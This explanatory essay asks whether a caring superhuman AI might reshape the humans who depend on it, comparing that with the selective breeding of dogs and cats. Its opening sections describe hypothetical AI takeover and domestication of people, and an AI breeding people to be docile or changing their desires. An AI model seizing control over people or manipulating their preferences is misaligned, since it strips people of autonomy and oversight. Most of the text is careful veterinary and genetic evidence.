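# Could a caring AI reshape the people who depend on it? The comparison with companion animals

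## What is the worry, and why compare people with pets?

The pug is a small, flat-faced dog that people breed for company. Many owners love their pugs and look after them well. Many pugs also struggle to breathe, because breeders kept choosing parents with shorter and shorter faces. Dogs with shortened skulls and flat faces are called brachycephalic. *Why Are You Keeping a Brachycephalic Dog?*, an interview study from March 2026, lists breathing trouble, eye disease, inflamed skin folds and spinal abnormalities among the results of such breeding. *The shape of suffering* (Brown, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), written for the British animal charity RSPCA, adds that extreme body shapes can interfere with play, sleep and exercise. It finds the same kind of breeding in rabbits, fish, horses, reptiles, rodents and birds, though researchers have documented less of the suffering in these animals.

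The people in this story may not have wished the dog any harm. This raises a question about anyone with great power over another. If you want someone to do well, could you still change them in ways that suit you but leave them worse off? Writers on artificial intelligence now ask this about machines. If AI systems become far more capable than people, even one that cares about people might, over years or generations, change them to fit its own idea of a good human life.

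In a relationship of care, the carer is the stronger party, and the dependent is the weaker one, whose life goes well or badly largely because of the carer's choices. Reshaping a dependent means changing its desires, its body, or its dispositions, which are its lasting tendencies to feel or act in certain ways. The carer's model of flourishing is its idea of what a good life for the dependent is.

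### From Butler to the Gresham lecture

People were compared with machines' domestic animals before computers existed. In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler under the name Cellarius. Butler imagined machines improving until people became to them "what the horse and the dog are to man". He wrote that people would probably be better off that way, since they treat their own animals kindly on the whole. Later in the letter he calls for the destruction of every machine, so it is hard to know how seriously he meant this. Butler expected machines to be kind because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones, much as farmers look after livestock because they are useful. That reason would no longer apply if machines learned to do those jobs themselves, a possibility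 Butler partly foresaw.

Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research, gave the idea its best-known form. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as warning that once computers had control, people might never get it back and would then survive only if the computers allowed it: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." In the same article, Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Darrach explained that a computer that could write its own programs might, without malice, write one that overrode its ethical instructions.

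For Minsky, being a pet was the good outcome and destruction was the alternative. His remark doesn't cover what happens to pets over the following few hundred generations.

The computer scientist Matt Jones came closer to that question in *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, a public lecture at Gresham College in London on 3 February 2026 (Jones, 2026). Jones described domestication as arriving with comfort and convenience, as when wolves lingered near campfires for warmth and scraps. Jones's two dogs have good food, healthcare, toys and affection, but another intelligence designs and monitors their world. The lecture compares possible human futures to the lives of different pets. In a "dog" life, AI orders people's groceries, catches illness before symptoms appear and keeps up their social lives, but they have fewer choices and gradually lose the ability to provide for themselves. In a "cat" life, people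 keep the right to refuse and to leave. Reptiles get choice within designed limits, birds get safety in a cage too small for their abilities, and fish depend entirely on a system that must never fail. As a remedy, Jones proposes "re-wilding", in which designers step back and leave people room for inefficient choices.

These are metaphors, and a lecture built on them is not evidence that AI is domesticating anyone. The lecture does shift attention from whether people survive to what sort of life they get. But the harms Jones names mostly concern freedom and effort, whereas the pug suffers physical harm.

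Others disagree about what an AI's care for people would achieve. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has proposed giving AI something like a mother's concern for people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to end in disaster, doubt that an AI with some care for people would leave them as they are. Philosophers in the republican tradition object to people depending on such an AI at all, arguing that even a kind owner's pet is unfree.

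### A carer that means well

A carer, in the sense used here, wants the dependent to do well. This excludes an AI that is hostile to people, one that destroys them because they are in its way, and one that neglects them. An owner who leaves a dog unfed cares too little, and caring more would fix the problem. But a pug's short muzzle can make breathing difficult however much its owner cares. A devoted owner can pay for surgery and keep the dog cool in summer, then buy another pug and add to the demand for short-muzzled dogs.

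Exploitation is harder to separate from care. *Are we the Wolves now?*, a forum post, imagines a superintelligent AI that breeds people to be docile, placid, specialised or in need of little upkeep, because such people serve its goals. The post compares these people with dogs, but its AI is more like a livestock breeder than a pet owner, because it doesn't particularly care whether anyone's life goes well.

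Some critics would say the same of pet owners. In a 1984 book quoted by Kirkus Reviews, the geographer Yi-Fu Tuan called the pet "a diminished being" that serves its owner's vanity and pleasure more than any essential need. If he were entirely right, owners would never have cared in the relevant sense, and the comparison with a caring AI would fail. He is probably only partly right. The reviewer found his account of power too reductive, and vanity is a poor explanation of why someone sits up all night with a sick dog. But owners do use the pets they love, and their affection can make their power hard to see. *Toward more equal and mutual human-pet relations*, a paper drawing on social psychology, uses the researcher Clive Wynne's term "super-dominance" for people's control over everything a dog needs. It warns that thinking of pets purely as friends makes misuse of that control harder to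 recognise.

Reshaping a person or animal can be good for them. Parents reshape their children when they teach them to enjoy reading, and a puppy is better off when it learns not to bolt into traffic. The worry is about reshaping that makes a dependent person's or animal's life worse, or that changes them so thoroughly that nobody can tell whether their life is worse.

### Three routes

Selective breeding is the slowest way to reshape a dependent. It means choosing which animals reproduce, so that chosen traits become more common or more extreme. *Pet Face*, a review of why people are drawn to pets, describes adult dogs as smaller and shorter in the face than wolves, and prone all their lives to bark, whine and seek attention as young wolves do. Selection for tameness, some of it unconscious, may have produced much of this, and breeders later exaggerated the infant-like features for looks.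 Breeding did not change any individual dog. A living pug never had a longer muzzle, so it is hard to say whom the breeder wronged (philosophers call this the non-identity problem). To reshape people this way, an AI would have to influence who has children with whom, or which embryos parents choose, and the change would take human generations.

Influence within a single life is much faster. Owners train, feed, reward, confine and keep company with an animal, and what they provide shapes its habits and wants. For people the equivalents are information, advice, company and praise, all of which AI systems already supply. Jones's examples are devices that interpret a baby's cries, software that tracks employees' moods, and sensors that watch over old people at home. Each has a built-in standard of what counts as normal or healthy, and so relies on someone else's model of flourishing.

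The remaining route is to change the body directly. Vets neuter cats and, in some places, remove their claws. For people, this route would mean drugs, surgery, implants or gene editing. Editing an embryo counts as both direct change and selection, since descendants can inherit the change.

A single pet cat can be confined indoors, neutered and selectively bred. *The burden of domestication* (Sandøe, Nørspang and colleagues, 2017) examines how these practices affect cats' health and behaviour, using a questionnaire sent to a representative sample of the Danish population and answered by 378 people who kept cats at home. Sandøe and colleagues note that the way people keep cats has changed dramatically in two centuries. A significant number of cats now live indoors, most are neutered, and many come from selective breeding. Presumably few of the owners thought they were reshaping their cats.

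### The argument, step by step

Stated in full, the case for worrying about a caring AI runs as follows. Each step needs a different kind of evidence.

1. *Many people who kept dogs and cats cared about them.* Surveys and interviews bear on this. In *Perception of dog health and attitudes towards BOAS grading among Danish owners*, a questionnaire study of French bulldogs from September 2025, nearly a third of the dogs had allergies or breathing problems, and over half of the owners called poor breathing a problem for the breed. More than 80% wanted another French bulldog all the same, and 64% thought their own dog healthier than others of its breed. That shows attachment. Whether it shows concern for the dog's own good is a further matter, and what owners give up when the dog falls ill would be better evidence.
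2. *By what they bred, bought and rewarded, people reshaped these animals.* The evidence comes from skeletons, genetics, breed records and experiments on behaviour.
3. *Some of the reshaping left the animals worse off.* Vets can measure breathing, pain and signs of distress. Deciding which measurements matter takes a theory of welfare, that is, of how well a life goes for the one who lives it.
4. *Care failed to prevent this because of the relation itself.* The carer had far more power, followed its own tastes or its own model of flourishing, and got little correction from the dependent. This is a causal claim, and history, economics and psychology bear on it.
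5. *An AI that cared about people could stand in the same relation to them.* Nobody has observed an AI that both cares about people and has an owner's power over them. The evidence is indirect: formal models of systems that serve preferences they can also change, experiments on what present AI does to its users, and arguments about what kind of care training would produce.
6. *So a caring AI might reshape people in ways that leave them worse off.* An analogy can support that "might". It cannot supply a probability.

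The argument depends mostly on the fourth and fifth steps. If affection failed to protect dogs because breeders knew no genetics, or because the people who loved the puppies hadn't chosen the parents, the failure might not carry over to an AI that understands genetics and makes the choices itself. People, unlike dogs, can also say that they object, but this protects them less if the AI can change what they want to object to.

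The pug is also a poor parallel for a caring AI. People bred pugs to have flat faces because they liked the look, not because they thought it was good for the dogs, and caring about the dogs did not stop them. An AI with no tastes of its own about people would avoid this version of the problem. The indoor cat is a closer parallel, because owners often keep cats inside for the cats' own sake.

### What counts as a good life for a cat

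Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* traces this scheme to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and then disputes it. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that one gets what one wants. Objective list theorists think that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for someone even if they bring no pleasure and the person never wanted them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, the most common view is that one theory covers every creature whose life can go well or badly, but some philosophers think people and animals need separate theories. If they are right, proof that dogs are worse off would be weaker evidence about what would make people worse off.

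Theories of well-being agree that a pug short of breath is badly off. It suffers, it cannot run when it wants to, and it lacks health, which almost anyone would list among the things that make a life good. The theories disagree about whether an indoor cat is badly off.

In *Calling a trade-off a trade-off in arguments for cat confinement*, Glanville, Hampton and Sandøe (2025) report that keeping a cat indoors protects it from traffic, infections, fights and poison, but also prevents it from roaming and hunting, which cats are still adapted to do. Indoor cats also have more behavioural problems and are more prone to obesity. Free-ranging cats have a median range of 2.5 square kilometres for females and 5.1 for males, while an Australian apartment averages around 130 square metres.

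Imagine a cat that lives to eighteen in such an apartment, well fed and seldom in pain, but cries at the door every evening. Suppose it gets more pleasure indoors than it would have in a shorter, riskier life outside. A hedonist should then approve of keeping it inside. A desire theorist will think its life goes much worse because it never gets what it most wants. And if the objective list includes exercising natural abilities, the cat is missing something whether or not it cries.

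Many hedonists would reject the supposition about pleasure. Abbate (2019), in *A Defense of Free-Roaming Cats from a Hedonist Account of Animal Well-Being*, argues that territorial behaviour is so pleasurable for cats that owners have a duty to let them out, at least by day and away from busy roads and large predators. Part of the dispute is therefore a factual disagreement about cats, which better studies could settle.

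The theories also disagree if the owner stops the crying by medicating the cat, or by breeding cats that do not care to go out, while the apartment and the meals stay the same. A hedonist sees a small gain, because one frustration is gone. On a simple desire theory, the cat's life has gone from thwarted to satisfied, although the cat has received nothing it used to want. An objective list theorist sees no improvement, and possibly a loss if the cat lost the ability along with the wish.

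Parfit argued against counting satisfied desires in this way, using the example of a drug that gives you a strong desire for it every morning. The drug is free and always available, taking it brings no pleasure, and going without it hurts. Starting on it would add thousands of satisfied desires to your life, but hardly anyone thinks it would make your life better.

Desire theorists can answer that only informed desires count, the ones a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an orphan who has trained as a monk from the earliest age and chooses to stay in the monastery, with no conception of life outside as a cook or a gardener. His preference is plausibly adaptive, meaning that he formed it by adjusting to limited options, so satisfying it may be poor evidence of welfare. Someone could tell the monk about gardening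 and ask him again, but this is impossible with a cat and would be of limited use with people who had learned most of what they know about the alternatives from their carer.

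## What has breeding done to the bodies of dogs and cats?

Selective breeding can change a body quickly. Bannasch, Famula and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of inbreeding, body size and morphology on health*, date most modern dog breeds to the last 200 years. Geneticists estimate the speed of such change with the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S

S, the selection differential, is the difference between the chosen parents' average and the whole population's. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences parents pass on to their young. R, the response, is how far the average moves in the next generation. Puppies would on average match their parents if heritability were 1, but if it were 0, choosing short-faced parents would not make the puppies' faces any shorter, because the puppies would not inherit whatever made their parents' faces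 short.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that muzzles in a population of small dogs average 50 millimetres, with a standard deviation of 5, and that heritability is 0.4. Breeders like a slightly shorter face, so they breed from dogs that average 45 millimetres. The selection differential is −5, the response is 0.4 × −5 = −2, and the puppies grow up with muzzles averaging 48. The breeders again choose parents 5 millimetres below the average, at 43, and the next generation averages 46. After ten generations, perhaps 25 years, the average is 30. If muzzle lengths follow a bell curve, only about one dog in 30,000 had a muzzle that short at the start. This can happen without any breeder wanting a 30-millimetre muzzle, because each one only has to prefer dogs with slightly shorter faces than the others around at the time.

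The example assumes that the population never runs short of genetic variation, but real selection tends to use it up. It also treats muzzle length as the sum of many small genetic effects. In real animals, particular mutations contribute to flat faces too, so some of the change probably came in jumps.

Selective breeding can also lengthen dogs' faces again, but only while some longer-faced dogs remain to breed from. In *Impact of Facial Conformation on Canine Health*, Packer, Hendricks and colleagues (2015) measured muzzle length as a fraction of the length of the cranium, the part of the skull behind the eyes. Among the Japanese Chins they examined, the longest muzzle was only 0.13 of the cranium's length, and they used a model to estimate that a dog of that breed and shape had an 83% risk of airway disease. Breeders who wanted to lower that risk might have to cross Chins with another breed.

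### Changes nobody chose

Selecting for one trait also changes others, because the same genes can affect several traits and because changing one part of a body alters the space left for the rest. Packer and colleagues mention lameness in high-yielding dairy cows and in chickens bred for meat. Geneticists call this a correlated response and can estimate it by multiplying R by the genetic change in the second trait that accompanies each unit of change in the first. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that genes which shorten the muzzle by 1 millimetre shorten the soft palate, the flap of tissue behind the roof of the mouth, by only 0.2 millimetres. Ten generations of selection then shorten the muzzle by 20 millimetres and the palate by only 4, but a breeder looking at the dog can't see the palate.

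Breed standards, the written descriptions that judges use at shows, seldom give a muzzle length at which breeders could stop. In the standards that Packer and colleagues collected, the British Kennel Club asks for a "relatively short" muzzle on a pug, and the American Kennel Club asks for an "extremely short" face on a bulldog. When the American club gives a figure, as it does for the Shih Tzu and the Boston terrier, it sets a maximum muzzle length but no minimum.

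The British club also tells breeders and judges to avoid exaggerations that harm health. But *Beauty versus the beast* (Youens, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) points out that the club asks for a tightly curled tail on pugs, a trait linked with spinal disease. Cat clubs have similar rules. A Persian's forehead, nose and chin should line up vertically in profile, according to *Flat-Faced or Non-Flat-Faced Cats?* (Berteselli, Palestrini and colleagues, 2023). The Munchkin cat's breed standard requires short legs, which come from a skeletal malformation caused by a large gene deletion, as *LTBP3 Frameshift Variant in British Shorthair Cats with Complex Skeletal Dysplasia* explains.

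### Closed studbooks and inbreeding

Kennel clubs usually register a puppy as a member of a breed only if both its parents are registered members. This closes the studbook, so no new genes come in. McMillan, Bielby and colleagues (2024), in *Longevity of companion dog breeds*, also point to the repeated use of popular sires, males that many breeders want as fathers. If one champion fathers a large part of a generation, his descendants soon have few possible mates except each other.

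Geneticists measure inbreeding with the inbreeding coefficient, F, the probability that an animal's two copies of a gene come from the same ancestor. The offspring of first cousins have an F of 0.0625, of half-siblings 0.125, and of full siblings 0.25. Bannasch and colleagues estimated F from the DNA of 49,378 dogs, because family trees that leave out early ancestors can understate it five- to tenfold. The average across 227 breeds was 0.249, almost the same as for the offspring of full siblings. Inbreeding builds up over many generations in a closed population, so a breed can reach this level even if breeders never mate siblings. Only 12 breeds were below 0.10.

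Inbreeding matters because many harmful gene variants are recessive, meaning they make an animal ill only if it inherits a copy from each parent. Suppose one in every hundred copies of a gene is faulty. In a large population that mates at random, one dog in 10,000 gets two faulty copies. At an F of 0.25, the expected share is about one in 390. That is an average over many possible breeds, because in any one closed breed the fault may die out by chance or become common.

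Bannasch and colleagues tested whether inbred breeds are less healthy, using a pet insurer's records, mostly from Sweden, for 162 breeds. They counted vet visits for anything other than routine care. Breeds with low inbreeding had 1% more of these visits than mixed-breed dogs, breeds with moderate inbreeding had 22% more, and breeds with an inbreeding coefficient above 0.25 had 29% more.

Some of that gap comes from size and shape. When the researchers left out flat-faced breeds and allowed for body weight, going from no inbreeding to an F of 0.40 raised the predicted number of visits for a 30-kilogram dog by 10%. At a fixed level of inbreeding, going from 5 to 60 kilograms raised it by 37%. There were exceptions in both directions. Border terriers, basenjis, collies and English setters are highly inbred but need little veterinary care, perhaps because their ancestors lost the most harmful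 variants. These figures are averages for whole breeds, so an owner cannot use them to judge whether a more inbred collie is sicker than a less inbred one.

A recognisable breed also does not require heavy inbreeding. Bannasch and colleagues found low levels of inbreeding in several breeds that are consistent in type, such as the Danish-Swedish farmdog.

### Flat-faced dogs

Brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome (BOAS) develops in flat-faced dogs because the skull has shortened but the soft tissue has not. The tongue, tonsils and soft palate are too big for the space that remains. Inside the nose, the scroll-shaped structures that warm the air keep growing until they press against each other, and the nostrils are often narrow. The dog has to pull harder for each breath, and over the years this suction can make the larynx collapse. Affected dogs snore, tire quickly and overheat, and even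 pleasant excitement can leave them in distress.

Packer and colleagues tested the link with face shape in two groups. The first was 700 dogs of many breeds that came to a referral hospital in England for any reason. Owners often think noisy breathing is normal for the breed, so the researchers did not rely on existing diagnoses. They measured the dogs' nostrils and asked owners about breathing at rest, on walks and during sleep. Seventy dogs had BOAS. It affected over 80% of dogs whose muzzle was less than a tenth as long as the cranium, and none whose muzzle was at least half as long.

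Patients at a referral hospital are not typical dogs, so the second group was 154 short-faced dogs, mostly from breeders. A vet examined each one before and after a five-minute walk and judged that 38% had BOAS. The relation between muzzle length and risk was almost the same as in the first group. About nine in ten pugs in each group had BOAS.

Tomlinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A cross-sectional study into the prevalence and conformational risk factors of BOAS*, later examined 898 dogs from 14 other breeds, listening to their airways before and after three minutes of running. Only 11% of Pekingese and 17% of Japanese Chins had no abnormal sounds. A 2016 study that used the same grading found that 7% of pugs, 10% of French bulldogs and 11% of bulldogs had none. Dogs with abnormal sounds were not necessarily ill, because the mildest grade covers noise that can be heard only with a stethoscope.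 Among Maltese, just one dog in 32 had any abnormal sounds. Owners volunteered their dogs, so the percentages may not hold for pets in general.

Muzzle length explained only about 16% of the variation between dogs with and without abnormal breathing sounds. King Charles spaniels have some of the flattest faces, yet 40% of them breathed silently. *Conformational risk factors of brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome (BOAS)* examined pugs, French bulldogs and bulldogs separately. It found a link between muzzle length and BOAS in only one of the three breeds, and that link was weak.

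These findings are compatible with those of Packer and colleagues. Nearly all pugs have extremely short muzzles, so muzzle length says little about which pugs will have trouble breathing, even though it predicts much of the difference in risk between a pug and a Labrador. Among very flat-faced dogs, nostril width, body fat and the internal anatomy of the airway also affect breathing. Breeders would therefore probably do better to choose parents by testing their breathing than by measuring their muzzles.

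*Prioritization of Appearance over Health and Temperament Is Detrimental to the Welfare*, a 2024 review of purebred dogs and cats, describes other problems caused by the same skull shape: shallow eye sockets that leave the eyes bulging and prone to ulcers, teeth crowded into short jaws, and puppies whose heads are too large for an easy birth.

### Cavalier King Charles spaniels

In Cavalier King Charles Spaniels, the back of the skull is too small for the part of the brain it holds (Shaw, McGonnell and colleagues, *Increase in Cerebellar Volume in Cavalier King Charles Spaniels with Chiari-like Malformation*, 2012). Part of the brain presses into the opening where the spinal cord leaves the skull, a condition called Chiari-like malformation. Researchers believe that this crowding disturbs the flow of fluid around the brain and cord, and that fluid-filled cavities then form inside the cord,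 a condition called syringomyelia. *Clinical predictors of syringomyelia in Cavalier King Charles Spaniels with chiari-like malformation* (2024) attributes the high number of affected dogs to decades of selection for a distinctive head.

In *The effect of MRI-based screening and selection on the prevalence of syringomyelia*, Limpens, Smits and colleagues (2024) examined MRI scans of 2,125 Cavaliers, most of them Dutch or Danish dogs whose owners were considering breeding from them. All but four had the skull malformation, and 38% had cavities in the spinal cord. These cavities were present in 28% of dogs scanned between the ages of one and three, and in 51% of those over five. The researchers counted any visible cavity, however small, and about three in five of the affected dogs had none wider than 2 millimetres. Only a limited number of affected dogs show outward signs, so the scans cannot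 establish how many Cavaliers are in pain.

Dutch breeders began scanning their dogs voluntarily in 2004, and scanning became compulsory for breeding dogs in 2011. Estimates of the heritability of syringomyelia range from 0.31 to 0.37, so selection against it should work. The share of scanned dogs with cavities fell from 38% of those born between 2010 and 2014 to 27% of those born in the next five years. Part of that fall may be because the later dogs were slightly younger when scanned.

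The breeder's equation suggests that the improvement was not greater because breeders continued to use affected dogs, which kept the selection differential small. Among 340 dogs whose parents had both been scanned, 186 had at least one affected parent. The skull malformation is harder to reduce by selection, since only four of 2,125 dogs were unaffected and breeders have almost none to choose from.

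### Scottish Fold cats

A variant of one gene, TRPV4, folds the Scottish Fold's ears forward. The variant is dominant, so one copy is enough. The gene helps control how cartilage and bone cells develop, so the variant can also deform the bones of the lower legs and narrow the joint spaces, a painful condition called osteochondrodysplasia. A pug breeder can at least look for a dog that has the breed's flat face and breathes well, but every cat whose ears fold because of this variant also carries the risk to its joints.

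It is uncertain how many Scottish Folds are ill. For *An estimation of osteochondrodysplasia prevalence in Australian Scottish Fold cats*, Velie, Milden and colleagues (2023) searched the records of 1,131 Scottish Folds at Australian veterinary clinics. Vets had diagnosed the disease in 12 of them, about 1%, and another 64 had signs that might have been due to it. The count is probably too low, because a diagnosis requires an X-ray and many records were incomplete. But earlier research had concentrated on severe cases and may have made the breed look worse than it is. In a blinded study that Velie and colleagues summarise, radiologists compared X-rays of Scottish Folds that had one copy of the mutation with those of straight-eared relatives. The folded cats tended to have more extensive bone changes, but none had outward signs of disease.

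Cats with two copies of the folded-ear variant fare worst. If both parents have one copy, on average a quarter of their kittens will inherit two. If one parent has one copy and the other has none, no kittens will inherit two, but on average half will still inherit one. Breeders can therefore avoid the severe form and keep the look, and in Japan they seem to have done so. Ukawa, Akashi and colleagues (2026) found in *Genetic Evidence of a Recent Decline and Crossbreed Distribution of TRPV4 c.1024G>T* that the share of Scottish Folds with two copies fell from 14.2% in 2017 to 1.9% in 2024, while the share with one copy did not change significantly.

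Breeders need a genetic test to manage this reliably. Matsumoto, Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Straightened Small Pinnae in TRPV4 c.1024G>T Heterozygous Cats*, report that in about one in eight cats with one copy of the variant, the ears straightened as the cat grew up, so a breeder could mistake a carrier for a safe mate.

### How long they live

McMillan and colleagues collected records of 584,734 British dogs from vets, insurers, charities and breed registries. Nearly half of the dogs had died. Median survival was 12.5 years overall. Among purebred dogs, it was 11.2 years for flat-faced breeds, 12.8 for those with medium-length skulls and 12.1 for long-faced ones. Large breeds died about ten months earlier than small ones.

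*Life tables of annual life expectancy and mortality for companion dogs* (Teng, Brodbelt and colleagues, 2022) used a different method, calculating the average age at death of 30,563 British dogs that died between 2016 and mid-2020. The two methods give very different answers for some breeds.

| Breed | Median survival, McMillan and colleagues | Life expectancy at birth, Teng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
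| Border collie | 13.1 years | 12.1 years |
| Labrador retriever | 13.1 | 11.8 |
| Crossbred dogs | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| Pug | 11.6 | 7.7 |
| Bulldog | 9.8 | 7.4 |
| French bulldog | 9.8 | 4.5 |

The figure of 4.5 years for French bulldogs is almost certainly too low. Annual registrations in Britain rose from 2,771 in 2011 to 39,266 in 2020, so most French bulldogs alive during the study were young, and so were most of those that died. McMillan and colleagues reduced this problem by including dogs that were still alive, but the French bulldogs in their study still lived almost three years less than the median dog.

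Purebred dogs in their data had a median survival of 12.7 years, compared with 12.0 for crossbreds, which does not support the common belief that mongrels outlive pedigree dogs. But the crossbred group included both first-generation crosses such as Labradoodles and dogs of unknown ancestry, and some of the records came from charities that rehome unwanted dogs. The researchers also did not know why each dog died, so they could not separate deaths from disease from those caused by accidents or from dogs being put down for their behaviour.

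Length of life is an incomplete measure of welfare. A pug can live to eleven and be short of breath for most of those years. *Longevity and mortality in Kennel Club registered dog breeds in the UK* notes that a shorter healthy life with a quick end may be better for a dog than a longer one with a painful decline.

### What pets have gained

Many breeds are healthy. Border terriers have a median survival of 14.2 years and Tibetan spaniels 15.2, even though breeders selected both for looks and kept them in closed studbooks. *Yorkshire Terriers under primary veterinary care in the UK* (2025) found a median age at death of 13.6 years. Estimates of life expectancy for pet cats range from 11.7 to 15.8 years, according to *Patterns of morbidity, multimorbidity, and mortality in aging cats* (2026).

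People also give these animals food, shelter and medicine. *Major medical causes by breed and life stage for dogs*, a survey of South Korean veterinary records, attributes a gradual rise in dogs' average lifespan to better nutrition, living conditions and veterinary care, including the prevention of infectious disease. It also reports that chronic and degenerative diseases have become more common as dogs live longer. The benefits of this care may well outweigh the harm from breeding for most pets, perhaps even for many flat-faced ones. But the care doesn't depend on harmful breeding, since a dog with a longer muzzle can have the same meals and vaccinations.

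Breeders have also repaired some of the damage. A variant that causes kidney cysts, and sometimes kidney failure, once affected around 40% of Persian cats. *Genetic epidemiology of blood type, disease and trait variants*, a survey of more than 11,000 cats, found that it had become much rarer since breeders began to test for it. Removing the variant doesn't change how Persians look. The most direct way to make pugs and French bulldogs healthier, however, is to give them longer faces, which is a less welcome change for their breeders. Some have tried crossing them with other breeds, and *A solution right under our nose?*, a study from August 2026, reports that the crosses were healthier, behaved much the same and got on as well with their owners as purebred dogs.

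## How has life with people changed what dogs want and how they behave?

Breeders can select for disposition as well as muzzle shape. Tandon, Kubinyi and colleagues (2024) cite a heritability of 0.23 for dogs' social interactions with people in *Canine hyper-sociability structural variants associated with altered three-dimensional chromatin state*. For willingness to make contact with people, the figure is 0.38 in German shepherds and only 0.03 in Rottweilers. By the breeder's equation, breeding only from the friendliest dogs would soon produce friendlier German shepherd puppies but would have almost no effect in Rottweilers.

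A dog's behaviour also depends on how people raise it. Much of the research on dogs and wolves is an argument about whether breeding or rearing made dogs the way they are.

### The Siberian foxes

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began to breed silver foxes for tameness, starting with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. An experimenter put a gloved hand into each fox's cage. Most of the founders were frightened of people, aggressive towards them or both, but a few explored the hand, as *Human Social Evolution* recounts. Belyaev bred from the foxes that reacted with the least fear. Only about 5% of the males and 20% of the females in each generation became parents, according to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*. After about ten generations Belyaev had foxes that sought human attention.

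Darwin had noticed that domestic animals of different species tend to share certain traits, such as floppy ears, patchy coats and longer breeding seasons. Belyaev thought that selection for tameness alone could produce the whole set, now called the domestication syndrome, and he tested this idea on foxes. Some of his foxes had floppy ears, white patches and turned-up tails, and many biologists took this as proof.

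Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced Belyaev's foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had bred foxes since the late 1800s. The farmers chose foxes for unusual coats, including white markings, and experts of the time believed that docile animals bred better. A photograph from 1922 shows a fur promoter holding one of the foxes. White patches and floppy ears had appeared in Canada before Belyaev selected anything, and the foxes were already unusually friendly. Belyaev started with exceptionally calm ones. When he tried the same thing with wild river otters, few of them bred in captivity and he gave up.

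The foxes' physical changes were also less striking than usually described. White patches occurred in 12% of the selected foxes and 1% of the unselected ones, and curled tails in 9% and 1%. Ears were slow to stand up in 0.23% and 0.17% of the two groups, respectively. Lord and colleagues found no data on whether the tamest foxes were the most likely to have these traits, and both populations were small enough that chance could produce large differences. A reply, *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accepts some of their points about the foxes' origins but calls their criteria for a domestication trait too restrictive.

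Both sides accept that the foxes' behaviour changed. Lord and colleagues agree that the selected foxes inherit differences in social development, including in the timing of the period when young foxes get used to others. The Canadian history explains why the change was so fast. Belyaev could make foxes friendly in ten generations because some of them were friendly already. People also vary a great deal in how sociable and docile they are, so an AI that influenced who had children would have variation to work with, although ten human generations take about 250 years.

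The selected foxes may also have been better off. They had lower levels of stress hormones than the unselected foxes, and not dreading their keepers presumably made their lives better, though only because they were kept in cages.

### Wolves that keep trying

Researchers compare dogs with hand-raised wolves to separate the effects of heredity from those of rearing. In *A Simple Reason for a Big Difference* (Miklósi, Kubinyi and colleagues, 2003), caretakers raised wolf pups in their homes from the fourth day of life and stayed with them around the clock. The dogs came from puppy classes. Both species learned equally fast to open a bin with meat inside or to pull meat out of a cage by a rope. The researchers then secretly fastened the lid or the rope and watched the animals for two minutes.

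In the bin test, five of seven dogs and two of seven wolves looked round at the person behind them. In the rope test, seven of nine dogs looked round, typically after about a minute, but only two wolves did. Miklósi and colleagues concluded that dogs have a genetic predisposition to look at people, because the behaviour was hard to produce in wolves even after so much human contact.

Turning to someone else is reasonable when a task is impossible, so Monique Udell of Oregon State University tested what dogs do when they could succeed alone. Her 2015 experiment, described in Smithsonian magazine's *Domestication Seems to Have Made Dogs a Bit Dim*, compared ten pet dogs, ten shelter dogs and ten wolves accustomed to people. Each had two minutes to get a sausage out of a plastic tub whose lid came off with some pawing and pulling. With a familiar person standing by, eight wolves opened the tub,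 but only one pet dog and no shelter dogs did. With nobody there, nearly all the wolves succeeded, along with one shelter dog and no pets. Udell then let dogs that had failed both times try again while a person encouraged them. Four of nine shelter dogs and one of eight pets opened the tub, so at least some of the dogs had been able to do it all along.

Udell suggested that life with people may have taught dogs not to try. Clive Wynne, who has worked with her on other research, put it more bluntly in Milius's *Wolves beat dogs at problem-solving test*: "We teach our dogs to be stupid". Owners scold dogs that steal sandwiches or raid kitchen cabinets, whereas the wolves lived outdoors and had probably been scolded much less. An eight-week-old puppy also opened the tub, which fits Wynne's explanation, though it was only one puppy.

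Udell, Dorey and Wynne (2010) had already set out the general disagreement in *What did domestication do to dogs*. The Domestication Hypothesis is that dogs evolved an inborn sensitivity to human gestures that wolves lack. Their own Two Stage Hypothesis is that any animal becomes sensitive to people by first accepting them as companions and then learning that following what they do brings rewards. If they are right, wolves and dogs with the same upbringing should behave much more alike than the Domestication Hypothesis predicts.

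Marshall-Pescini, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *The role of domestication and experience in ‘looking back’ towards humans*, gave an unsolvable task to 15 wolves and 14 mixed-breed dogs raised in the same way at a research centre in Austria. They also tested 19 pet dogs in Vienna and 11 free-ranging dogs in India. Every dog looked round at a person, and so did 11 of the wolves. Three of the other four wolves spent more than 170 of the 180 seconds working at the container, which left them little time to look at anyone. The wolves were more persistent than the dogs, and once the researchers allowed for how long each animal kept trying, wolves and dogs no longer differed in how soon or how long they looked.

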